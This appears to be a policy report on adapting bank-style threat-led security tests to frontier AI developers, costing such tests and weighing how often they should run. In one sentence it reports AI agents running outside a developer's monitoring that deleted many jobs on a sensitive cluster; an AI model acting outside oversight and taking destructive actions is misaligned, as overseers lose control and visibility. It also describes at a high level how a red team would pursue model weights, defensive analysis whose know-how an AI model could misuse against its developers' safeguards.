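# Cost, frequency and proportionality of threat-led security tests for frontier AI developers

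## What a threat-led test is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A threat-led test is a controlled attack on an organisation's live systems. The testers use intelligence about the criminals or spies who would plausibly target that organisation to copy their methods. Financial regulators developed the practice for large banks, starting with the Bank of England's CBEST scheme. The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common European framework, which it revised in 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires these tests, which it calls threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), for the financial firms that supervisors designate.

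The same method could apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some proposals would have government teams carry out the attack. The main target would be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Such a test would examine the developer's own defences. Developers and outside evaluators have other tests for what the models can do.

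### One test from start to finish

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suits firms that matter to the financial system and whose IT is mature enough for them to learn from a sophisticated attack. One example is a bank whose payments system a whole country relies on. The bank manages the whole test and is responsible for its safety. It appoints a control team of a few insiders, the only people in the bank who know about the test. Even the blue team, the staff who defend the network day to day, is not told. A test manager at the supervising authority follows the work and checks that it meets the rules. The control team then hires two outside providers, one to gather threat intelligence and one to supply the red team, which carries out the attack.

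The control team then scopes the test. It lists the bank's critical functions, together with the people, processes and technology behind each, and sets the red team concrete goals, such as gaining the power to release a payment without a second approval. The authority has to agree to the scope, because otherwise a bank could leave out the systems it worries about most.

The intelligence provider then studies who would attack this bank, how they work, and what they could find out about it. This research can be fairly intrusive. The ECB lists searching the dark web, collecting employees' passwords, deceiving people by email or telephone, and visiting the premises under a false identity, and it tells firms to have lawyers review all of this beforehand. The research leads to a few scenarios, one of which might involve a criminal gang that starts from a supplier's stolen login.

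The red team carries out those scenarios on the live systems that serve the bank's customers for at least twelve weeks, the minimum under DORA's rules. It moves slowly, because a real intruder would try not to set off alarms. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up, such as a working staff account, so that one strong defence does not use up the whole test. The ECB warns that the attack could crash or damage a live system or expose data, so the control team watches throughout and can stop the test.

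The blue team learns about the test only when the attack ends. The red and blue teams each write an account of the attack, then replay it together step by step. In this review, the bank might learn that an alarm went off on the ninth day and an analyst closed it as a false positive. It could not have learned this from defenders who knew that a test was under way. The bank then writes a remediation plan that lists each weakness, its cause, the fix and a deadline.

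Finally, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other countries can rely on it instead of ordering their own. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. The ECB states that a test has no pass or fail, and a bank can receive the attestation even if the red team reached every goal.

An ordinary penetration test is much narrower than a threat-led test. The tester looks for technical flaws and bad settings, often in a single system in isolation. The ECB grants that this gives a useful and detailed picture, but it leaves out most of what a targeted intruder would try. A tester who examines only the payments server may find no faults in it, while a red team reaches the same server through a helpdesk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing. An attack path is a chain of weaknesses like this that ends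 at the protected asset. A threat-led test is meant to find attack paths and to establish whether anyone notices an intruder on them.

No part of the method is specific to banks. The ECB calls its framework sector-agnostic and names telecommunications and utilities as sectors a country could add.

### What a frontier developer has to protect

A test of an AI developer would target the model weights instead of a payments system. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) explains that a thief could take the weights over a network or by getting physical access to the machines that hold them. A stolen copy would lack the filters, customer checks and monitoring that developers use with their public models.

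The stolen model might also be better than anything on sale. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal-only model, "Model 2". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time. Developers also hold dangerous research findings. In early December 2026, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards.

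States have an obvious interest in frontier AI developers' work, and the companies act as if they know it. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. The head of the intelligence firm Strider said in the same outlet that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

The field usually measures security on a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each corresponding to a class of attacker that the defences can probably stop. RAND grades the attackers on a matching scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5).

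| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Who that is |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | OC2 | Professional hackers who take what opportunity offers |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4 | The leading state hacking services, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

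The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here. At SL3 a developer can keep out criminals, and at SL4 it can also expect to keep out a foreign intelligence service, at least one that has not made the theft a national priority.

### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating applies to the companies, not to particular models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*).

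Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require the companies to do a lot more.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not confirm the story.

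Anthropic made a good point about method in its reply. A reviewer with no access to the systems may miss a control that works well or a weakness that no document mentions, so the rating could be too low or too high. But the reply is a weak defence against the main charge, because Anthropic had already conceded most of that charge in August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, says the company designed its current protections, called ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It lists as "out of scope" sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's maker). Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of protecting against these two groups. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist credited the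 company with naming theft by states as out of scope "rather than papering over it".

The company also expects the problem to get harder. As ai.rud.is summarised the argument, computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, and models improve faster than defences do. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive each time a developer closes off another way of extracting a model's abilities, for example by vetting customers more strictly. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry name SL4 (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), a level above where the reviews put the company.

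The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both accept that a capable state could probably break in, but whether Anthropic fully reaches SL3 remains open. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. This is an inference from two published definitions, and the reviewers may have had other reasons for doubt.

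### Why inside access matters

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle even this narrower question from what the company has published. Anthropic lists ten controls around its model weights, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for any access to the weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It attaches caveats to six of the ten, but redacts the caveats and doesn't identify which six controls they apply to. This is reasonable because a public list of weak points would mainly help attackers, but readers then have to take the strength of the controls on trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but, according to thezvi, did not.

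In a threat-led test, the red team works on the company's real systems, so the company cannot object that the testers lacked access. The findings go to the control team and the authority and are not published. The red team would not have to steal any model weights to show that they could be stolen, because reaching a harmless marker file in the same storage would be enough.

A covert test would also measure how long an intruder can go undetected, and two public incidents give some cause for worry. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a hole in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential for using its models. The key let them into models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody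 had reached the weights. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounted that the company found out only through an outside tip, after the path had been open for several weeks. In another incident, AI agents running outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and ai.rud.is pointed out that the deletion itself was how anyone found out.

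There are small precedents for letting outsiders attack an AI developer's systems. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the pipeline Anthropic uses to monitor internal use of its models, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. The tester had inside access, but the exercise covered only monitoring and did not include an attempt to steal model weights. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A funded red team with twelve weeks and good intelligence should learn much more than these three people did.

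A red-team test could still be useful to Anthropic, which has already admitted that it cannot stop a determined state, because the admission does not identify an attack path. Rosen's remedies are to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, and they would also slow model development. A developer that must give up speed for security has good reason to find out which of these would have stopped the intruder. Anthropic also claims to stop criminals and corporate spies, and a red team that imitates them can test that claim directly.

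A red team that reaches the weights proves that an attack path exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a foreign intelligence service may have more time, more people and zero-days that no commercial tester owns. Such a failure therefore cannot establish SL4, and omitting a pass mark is as appropriate for AI developers as it is for banks. Better intelligence would somewhat narrow the gap between testers and states. Rosen argued that the companies need access to classified threat assessments, and testers would need it too to imitate a state convincingly.

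The case for testing developers in this way is thus fairly strong in principle. Whether it holds up in practice depends on how much a test on this scale, against opponents this capable, would cost and who would pay for it. It also depends on how often full tests are repeated. The ECB treats three years as the normal interval because of the resources and expense involved, but an AI developer may replace its models and much of its computing infrastructure long before then. Finally, it depends on whether the rule would be proportionate, meaning that it achieves its aim, burdens firms no more than necessary, and is worth its cost. A supervisor of frontier developers would have only a handful of companies over which to spread the cost of running the regime, whereas a financial supervisor can spread it over many banks.

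## What one test costs

In its 2020 impact assessment for DORA, the European Commission estimated that a threat-led test costs €250,000 to €500,000, depending on scope. This is the closest thing to an official price. The Commission attributes the range to respondents in a public consultation in the main text, but according to the annex, only one respondent supplied it. The same respondent thought a security test at a non-financial firm would cost only €30,000 to €50,000.

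The Commission then scaled the figure up. It counted about 21,000 financial firms in the EU, assumed that 1% of them were significant, and estimated that at least half of those already underwent such tests. That left about 100 firms to be newly tested, at a total cost of €25 million to €50 million. *Strengthening digital operational resilience in the financial sector* (Tuominen, 2020), a briefing for the European Parliament, repeats this total without adding new evidence about the price.

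There seems to be no official British price per test, although the authorities run CBEST for finance and a similar scheme for telecoms. Unofficial figures deserve little trust. DORA Penetration Testing's *RTS on TLPT* (2024), published on an anonymous website, advises firms to budget €150,000 to €400,000 and to allow nine to twelve months. This budget overlaps with the official range, but the website may have based its figures on that range.

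The European Supervisory Authorities (2019), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, reported the cost of testing as a share of all spending on information technology. They drew on a survey of banks and banking federations that produced ten replies, four of them from respondents that had taken part in a threat-led test. In three cases the cost of testing could be separated from the rest of the security budget, and the share was between 0.1% and 0.3%. The authorities warned that the sample was too small to be representative.

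The Commission quoted a price of €250,000 to €500,000 per test alongside a figure of 0.1% to 0.3% of the firm's IT budget. The two agree only for firms with IT budgets between about €80 million and €500 million. By the Commission's count, the six largest EU banks together spent about €24 billion a year on IT, an average of €4 billion each. At 0.1% to 0.3% of that average, a test would cost €4 million to €12 million.

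Perhaps the three cases came from smaller banks, or the percentage includes staff time that the price leaves out. The cost of a test also probably grows more slowly than the IT budget, since a red team follows a few attack paths however many systems the bank owns. The percentage is close to useless for a frontier developer. By that percentage, a company that spends €10 billion a year on computing would face a bill of €10 million to €30 million, mostly because it trains large models, and a bigger training cluster does not need proportionally more testers. It makes more sense to estimate the bill from the labour required.

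### A worked bill

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) sets minimum team sizes. The red team needs a manager and at least two testers, and the intelligence provider needs a manager and at least one analyst. Suppose a developer hires slightly more than the minimum, with four testers who attack for twelve weeks. At five days a week that makes 240 person-days. Add 40 days of intelligence work, and charge everyone at €1,500 a day:

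- Red team: 240 × €1,500 = €360,000
- Threat intelligence: 40 × €1,500 = €60,000
- Both providers: €420,000

This is in the upper half of the official range. The day rate also looks about right, at least for ordinary work. Cyphere, a vendor of security tests, gives a rate of £1,200 to £1,500 a day for accredited testers in Britain in 2026. At about €1.15 to the pound, that is €1,380 to €1,725, so the providers' bill would be roughly €386,000 to €483,000.

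But Cyphere's rates are for ordinary penetration tests, and the people who lead threat-led tests are more experienced. At €2,500 a day, the same 280 days would cost €700,000. The worked bill also leaves out the time testers need to write their report and replay the attack with the defenders. Two more weeks for all four testers would add €60,000. Hiring only the minimum red team of three would cut the original figure to €330,000. So €420,000 is a reasonable central guess for the two providers, though the actual cost could exceed it by more than it could fall short.

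The company's own labour is harder to estimate. Seven respondents to the 2019 survey estimated that one test takes 1 to 50 full-time equivalents of internal staff, or 0.1% to 5% of the firm's IT staff. The European Supervisory Authorities did not state how long those people worked on the test, so converting the range into money requires guesswork. They added that the true figure might be higher if it included lawyers, risk managers and business staff.

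A modest guess is that one test takes 350 days of staff time, or about 1.6 person-years, which is near the bottom of the surveyed range. This assumes that the leader of the control team spends half of a working year on the test (110 days) and three other members spend a day a week on it over 44 working weeks (132 days). Defenders and system owners need a total of 80 days for the replay and their own report, and lawyers and procurement staff need 28. If a day of staff time costs a bank €800, the total is €280,000. A frontier developer competes for some of the best-paid engineers in the world, so its staff might cost €2,000 a day, which would bring the total to €700,000.

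The supervising authority also needs staff. Under the Dutch version of TIBER-EU, the central bank needed three to four staff to run six or seven tests a year, and eight to nine to run twelve to fifteen. That is roughly half to three quarters of a person-year per test, partly because test managers work in pairs. At €120,000 per person-year, 0.6 of a person-year costs about €70,000 per test. A new authority running only a few tests would pay more per test because its fixed costs would be spread over fewer of them.

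| Item | Assumption | Bank | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 240 days at €1,500 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Threat intelligence | 40 days at €1,500 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Company's own staff | 350 days at €800 or €2,000 | €280,000 | €700,000 |
| Authority's staff | 0.6 person-years | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Total | | €770,000 | €1,190,000 |

The staff rates are assumptions, and different rates would change the developer's total a lot. At the assumed rates, the two providers' invoices, which people usually mean by the price of a test, make up only about a third of that total, and the developer's own engineers cost more than the red team.

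A company might also have to pay for the test several times. In the 2019 survey, two respondents could have faced up to two tests a year within the EU and another up to three, because national authorities did not yet have to accept each other's results. Firms with business elsewhere might have needed one to three more. The European Commission estimated that a cross-border bank would save between €250,000 and €2 million by undergoing one test instead of two to five. Frontier developers sell in America, Britain and the EU, so a test that only one of them recognises would be much worse value than one that all three accept.

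### The shortage of testers

The ECB requires at least five years' experience from the managers of both teams and at least two from everyone else. The three core members of the red team must have at least five earlier assignments between them, and their employer must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. British requirements look stricter. According to Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming*, a vendor's page, the certified manager and the certified specialist on a CBEST test each need 14,000 hours of penetration testing, which is about eight years of full-time work if a tester manages 1,700 hours a year. They also need 4,000 hours of testing financial institutions.

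Few people are qualified to run these tests. Dutch financial firms that had undergone them told supervisors that the top end of the market was small and that quality varied with the individuals on the team. When the EU drafted its detailed testing standards, it received 111 responses, and the European Commission reported that respondents mostly thought the requirements for providers were too strict given how few providers there were. These firms had an interest in cheaper tests, but the supervisors had already worried in 2019 that there would not be enough skilled and reliable testers if many firms needed them at once.

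Testing five frontier developers in the same year would take about 20 red-teamers, which would not add much to total demand. But it would be hard to find 20 who know how a company trains and serves large models and can also imitate an intelligence service, because most people who know these systems well work for the developers. If a scheme for AI copied the British rule on experience in the sector, and required 4,000 hours of attacking AI developers instead of banks, hardly anyone would qualify.

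The rules on independence would further shrink the pool of providers. The ECB bars a provider whose earlier or current services to the firm create a conflict of interest, and it strongly recommends a new provider for every test. The obvious candidates in AI already work for the developers. One is Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluations and security audits to frontier laboratories and governments. Before testing a developer it had worked for, Irregular might have to show that the earlier work no longer influenced its judgement.

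Irregular's staff also helped to write the field's main list of priorities, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Gekker and colleagues collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and refined them in a workshop. The participants ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so they seem to have seen the specifications more as a cheap improvement than a decisive one. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people followed its advice, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

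The recommendation is sensible despite this interest. Without a shared specification, a developer can't easily tell whether an expensive bid would get it better testers. A scheme could also begin with mixed teams, for instance two experienced bank testers and two engineers who used to run AI clusters. In exceptional circumstances, the ECB allows a firm to hire providers who don't meet some of the minimum requirements, if the firm takes measures to reduce the risk and the test manager does not object. This exception would probably be the norm in the first few years of an AI scheme.

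### Outages and leaks

The example bill excludes any losses if the test attack crashes a live system or exposes data. A developer faces this risk both in the systems that serve customers and in those that train its next model.

Stopping a training cluster is expensive. If 100,000 processors cost €2 an hour each, the cluster costs €200,000 an hour, and an outage of slightly over two hours wastes as much as the two providers' combined fees. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they would normally lose only the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. If there is a 2% chance that the red team causes ten lost hours, the expected loss is €40,000. That is small compared with the rest of the bill, but a developer that did lose ten hours would lose €2 million.

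Based on these numbers, which are only illustrative, the control team's constant monitoring of the attack seems worth the staff time. A developer could also schedule the riskiest steps between two training runs, but that would make the test less realistic, since a real intruder would not wait.

The cost of a leak is harder to estimate. The ECB expects testers to find sensitive or business-critical data, and it asks providers to show how they will store, report and destroy it. It also recommends that a provider use a code name for the client in its internal paperwork, because the security profession is small and someone at the provider may know someone on the blue team. The same concern applies to AI security, where even fewer people work.

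The most dangerous product of the test may be the red team's report. It describes a working route to the model weights, and until the developer closes that route, the report would help a foreign intelligence service more than months of its own scouting. The service could steal the report from the testing company instead of the developer, and a firm with a few dozen employees is unlikely to have better defences than OpenAI or Anthropic.

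The insurance that the ECB requires would not help much here, because a payout would not recover a stolen model. Keeping the information from spreading would be better protection. The testers could work only on machines the developer owns and controls, and leave their notes there when the job ends. European supervisors favour a similar approach for banks, in which detailed findings stay with the tested firm and no central database of weaknesses exists for anyone to steal. Vetting the testers would also help, though it would make them even scarcer.

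Some exposure remains. But a developer already trusts employees, cloud companies and suppliers with its weights, and four vetted testers working for twelve weeks add fairly little to that exposure. The added risk is worth taking if the test finds a route that a spy might otherwise have used.

### The price of imitating a state

Everything so far assumes a red team of the size that banks hire. RAND gives a rough budget for each class of attacker on its OC1 to OC5 scale. This table compares the top three budgets with what the same number of people would cost at €1,500 each per day, counting 220 working days in a year.

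| Attacker | RAND's budget for one operation | The same people at commercial rates |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 | About 10 people, up to $1 million | €0.9 million for 12 weeks |
| OC4 | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | €33 million |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | About €1 billion for three years |

A team of four testers is smaller than a crime syndicate, the kind of attacker in OC3. To match OC3, a developer would need about ten testers, and with the same 40 days of intelligence its providers would charge €960,000. Ten would be the natural team size for testing Anthropic's claim that it can keep out cybercriminals. A smaller team can still do some of what a syndicate could, because testers don't risk prison and can ask the control team for help when they get stuck.

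At OC4, the commercial price is more than three times RAND's figure of $10 million. Split among one hundred people, RAND's figure comes to $100,000 each, which covers little more than wages. A state can run the operation on that budget because it has already paid for its hacking tools, network of hijacked computers and agents abroad. A commercial team would have to build or rent these, and could not legally obtain some of them.

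Some commercial tests are already presented as imitating state attacks. Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* describes TBEST, the British scheme for telecoms, as a simulation of a well-resourced attack by a nation state or a large criminal organisation. Such a test can copy a state's known methods, such as how a particular hacking group moves between machines, but not a year of patient work by 100 people.

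The cheapest way to narrow this gap is to give the red team things that a state would have spent its budget on. Much of that budget goes on getting in. A state might spend months persuading an engineer to cooperate, or use up a zero-day on an internet-facing server. The control team can provide the same access at no cost by issuing a working engineer's account, which stands in for a recruited insider, or administrator rights on one server, which stand in for the zero-day. The red team can then spend its twelve weeks testing what an intruder could do next and whether anyone would notice.

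This suits frontier developers. Anthropic would learn little from spending heavily to prove that a determined state can get in, since it already admits this. It would learn more from testing whether someone with an engineer's account could copy the weights without a second person's approval, and how many days would pass before anyone acted on an alarm.

The method's weakness is that it does not test whatever the control team grants. A red team that starts with an engineer's account does not show how hard it is to recruit an engineer. If the control team also hands over the second approver's account and switches off an alarm, the red team will reach the weights, but the test will show only that these three failures together are enough. The control team should therefore grant only what a state could plausibly obtain, and the final report should list each grant next to the result it made possible.

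A serious test of this kind might use eight testers for 24 weeks and 120 days of intelligence work, or 1,080 person-days in all. The providers would charge €2.16 million, at €2,000 a day because the work needs rarer skills. If the time spent by the developer's and the authority's staff also doubles, it adds about €1.5 million. The total of roughly €3.7 million is three times the cost of the ordinary test and about a ninth of the cost of hiring 100 testers for a year.

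No similar shortcut works for OC5. A commercial firm cannot hire 1,000 people for one client and keep the project secret for years. It also cannot bribe or threaten employees, tap telephone networks, or tamper with hardware on its way to a data centre, all of which a determined state might do. Even with unlimited money, its testers could not imitate the secret techniques of the best state services, because they do not know them. Gekker and colleagues describe a similar imbalance for defenders, since the threat from states exceeds what any company can address alone. They therefore want governments to share classified intelligence with the laboratories and help pay for security measures that no company could justify commercially.

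Government testers could close some of the remaining gap. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends exercises in which teams from the US intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure. The paper is mainly about secret tampering with models, but an intruder who can alter the weights has usually done most of the work needed to copy them. These teams would bring skills and secret knowledge that are not for sale. However, the same people could be spying on foreign governments instead, and a zero-day used on a closely monitored company network may not stay secret. Even an intelligence agency would not assign 1,000 people to a test for several years, so a government exercise could usefully try a few OC5 techniques but would not cover the full range.

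AI may be changing these figures. RAND published its budgets in 2024, two years before a three-person Hacktron team broke into OpenAI with help from AI. If AI does part of the work, ten people may soon be able to do what used to take many more. That would make a given test cheaper, but it would help criminals and states just as much, so a developer might have to spend the same amount to keep up with them.

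### Repairs are a separate bill

A threat-led test nearly always finds something to fix, and the fixes can cost far more than the test. In the consultation on DORA, one operator of financial market infrastructure expected to spend about €100 million upgrading its old systems, which is 200 to 400 times the official price of a test. The European Commission did not estimate the one-off cost of improvements across the sector because firms started from such different positions. It noted that four large EU banks already planned to spend a combined €1.1 billion or so a year on cybersecurity.

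The same would hold for AI developers. Isolating the systems that hold the weights from outside networks might require new hardware and slow research, and delaying a major model could easily cost more than a hundred tests. These expenses should not be counted as part of the cost of testing, because the weakness existed before the red team found it, and a developer that wants to protect its weights has to fix it however it learns of it.

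A compulsory test does cause some of the spending on repairs, because it comes with a remediation plan and deadlines, and some firms would otherwise have put the repairs off for years. A regulator could fairly include that part when it judges the rule as a whole, provided it also counts the thefts that the repairs prevent. It should not count the repairs as a cost of the test and then credit the extra security to some other policy.

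The cost of a test should include checking the repairs. Cyphere puts a retest after an ordinary penetration test at £2,000 to £5,000. Retracing an attack path through a frontier developer's network would take longer. Two testers working for two weeks would cost €30,000 at the rate used above, plus the cost of any time the developer's engineers spend with them.

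## Why financial firms are tested about every three years

The ECB justifies its three-year norm in a single sentence of TIBER-EU, which cites only resources and cost. The ECB does not argue that a bank's defences stay sound for three years, or that attackers need that long to develop new methods.

In the EU, the interval is also a legal requirement. DORA's Article 26, reprinted in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires designated firms to carry out a threat-led test at least every three years. The authority may ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risk profile and operational circumstances. Three years is therefore a default, and a low-risk firm could be allowed a longer gap.

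The ECB's sentence comes from the 2025 revision of its framework, more than two years after the EU adopted DORA, so it may be a later justification for the three-year interval rather than the original reason for it. The recitals (explanatory statements) that Springlex prints beside Article 26 don't explain the interval either. One of them discusses the cost of testing, but as a reason to limit the tests to a small percentage of firms.

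### The calendar of one test

A test starts when the authority notifies the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which contains the detailed rules under DORA, sets most of the deadlines after that. The ECB gives typical durations for the intelligence work and for planning the attack.

| Stage | Time | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the control team, scoping, hiring providers | At most 6 months | 26 |
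| Threat intelligence | Usually 4 to 6 weeks | 4–6 |
| Planning the attack | Usually 2 to 3 weeks | 2–3 |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | 12 |
| Both teams' reports, replay and joint exercises | At most 10 weeks | 10 |
| Authority checks the reports | No fixed limit | ? |
| Summary and remediation plan | At most 8 weeks | 8 |
| Total | | 62–65, plus the authority's check |

A test that uses all the time allowed takes about 15 months, or roughly 40% of the three years. The attack itself takes less than 8%.

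Suppose an authority notifies a bank on 1 January 2027. The bank finishes preparing by the end of June, and the red team attacks from about September to the end of November. The bank submits its remediation plan around April 2028. If the next notification arrives in January 2030, the bank will have had about 21 months to carry out the plan. It can fix a critical flaw much sooner, because the ECB lets the control team start repairs during the attack, as long as the repairs disturb the test as little as possible.

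Most durations in the table are upper limits or typical values, and only the attack has a minimum. The British timetable is shorter. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about 34 weeks, or just under eight months: 6 weeks for launching the test and hiring providers, 10 for intelligence, 14 for planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack, and 4 for closing the test. However, the average project takes 9 to 12 months. According to the guide, the timing depends on how efficiently the firm hires providers, whether providers are available, and what the remediation plan involves.

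If a European firm could prepare in 6 weeks, as the British timetable suggests, its test would take 42 to 45 weeks plus the authority's check. The firm could barely fit in a full test every year, and would have at most 10 weeks between submitting one remediation plan and starting the next test. The second red team would find many of the same weaknesses because the firm would not have had time to fix them. This is a good argument against full tests every year, but a weaker one against a two-year interval, which would leave about nine months for repairs even after a 15-month test.

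### Some systems wait longer

A firm may be tested every three years while some of its critical functions are tested less often. DORA requires each test to cover several or all of a firm's critical functions. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers a maximum of ten functions per test adequate. A bank with 20 critical functions that tested a different ten every three years would test each one every six years.

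The red team may not attack every function in scope. The firm selects at least three scenarios, and which functions the red team attacks depends on those scenarios and on how far it gets. The attestation therefore has to list any in-scope functions that nobody tested.

A firm that uses its own staff as the red team needs to hire outside testers only for every third test, or once every nine years at the normal interval. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must use outside testers every time.

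A frontier developer would have less need to rotate its targets, because every test could include the systems that hold the model weights. But if it used an internal red team, nine years would be a very long time to wait for an external assessment.

### Intervals in other schemes

Other threat-led schemes use the same basic method, but their intervals differ.

| Scheme | Firms or bodies tested | Interval |
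|---|---|---|
| TIBER-EU | Mainly important financial firms in Europe | Three years as the norm |
| DORA | Designated financial firms in the EU | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| CBEST | Important financial firms in Britain | No fixed interval |
| iCAST | Hong Kong banks with medium or high inherent risk | Generally three years |
| GBEST | Major UK government departments | Long-term aim of at least every five years |

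Britain has the most flexible arrangement for testing financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the country's two main financial supervisors regularly agree on a list of firms to test. A firm can also ask for a test, and the regulator can request one after an incident, so a firm may be tested well before it would otherwise have been chosen.

PwC's *HKMA Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative* (2021) describes three years as the general frequency for the assessments required by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor. It adds that banks should consider an earlier assessment if their risk rating, business or technology changes. But the major retail banks had four years between their first two iCAST deadlines. HKMA's *Implementation of Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework* (2018) gave the first group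 of 30 institutions, which included these banks, until the end of June 2018. HKMA's *Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative 2.0* (2020) gave them until the end of June 2022 for the next round.

HKMA had reviewed and revised the whole scheme in between, which probably explains the extra year. It also spread the second round over 18 months. It assigned the remaining banks to two groups by size and cyber risk, with deadlines in March and December 2023.

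GBEST, the British government's scheme, suggests even more strongly that resources affect how often tests happen. CREST, the body that certifies testers for CBEST, reports that the Cabinet Office obtained funding for several GBEST tests a year and hopes eventually to test every major department at least once every five years. If there were 20 such departments and money for four tests a year, the interval would be five years however great the threat. Foreign spies presumably want access to government departments at least as much as to banks, yet the departments have the longest interval in the table.

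Singapore's scheme, AASE, comes from the Association of Banks in Singapore. Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, compared it with TIBER-EU and three other schemes in *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (June 2026). It found that AASE and iCAST do not put the regulator in charge of a test as TIBER-EU does, while CBEST and Canada's I-CRT come closer. A regulator that starts each test and follows it to the end can more easily enforce an interval between tests, but it needs enough staff for every scheduled test.

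It is too early to judge how authorities will use their power under DORA to change the interval for particular firms. *Digital operational resilience testing*, from the Austrian Financial Market Authority (FMA), gives the first testing window as 17 January 2025 to 16 January 2028. A firm tested in 2025 is not normally due again until 2028, so authorities have had little reason to grant longer intervals. Early repeat tests would now compete with other firms' first tests for test managers. The FMA already checks the test schedule against its IT audit schedule to avoid putting a firm under extreme strain.

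### The tests in between

Banks also test their security between threat-led tests, which are the top layer of a larger programme. DORA requires the lower layers even of firms that never undergo a threat-led test.

At least once a year, a firm must test all the systems that support its critical functions. FMA also lists larger changes, upgrades and incidents as reasons to test. A bank that moves its payments system to a new cloud provider in March should therefore test it then, even if its yearly test is due in November.

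Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 25* reproduces the list of tests a firm can choose from, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews, physical security checks, questionnaires and ordinary penetration tests. FMA does not expect every firm to use all of them, and the depth and frequency of testing depend on the firm's size, complexity and risk. A firm's own staff can do the testing if they are independent of what they test. The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, also wants the tests to show whether a firm can apply remedies quickly enough to limit a disruption.

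DORA is stricter with central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, and with central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. They must assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application or infrastructure component that supports a critical function. A clearing house that makes 50 such changes a year would run 150 assessments in the three years between threat-led tests. The timing of this lower layer of testing therefore depends on how often systems change, and only the layers above it follow a fixed schedule.

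The lower layers of testing cost less because they examine less. They seldom follow a whole attack path, so a path could stay open until the next threat-led test. The yearly tests may still close it by chance if they lead the firm to fix one of its steps.

The threat-led test has the opposite weakness, since it examines a few attack paths closely over a few months. The ECB calls its tests "snapshots". A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* similarly criticised CBEST tests as "limited point in time assessments", although 13 of them had identified 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 each. The commentator still valued external tests but wanted them to supplement effective internal testing, more of which should be automated.

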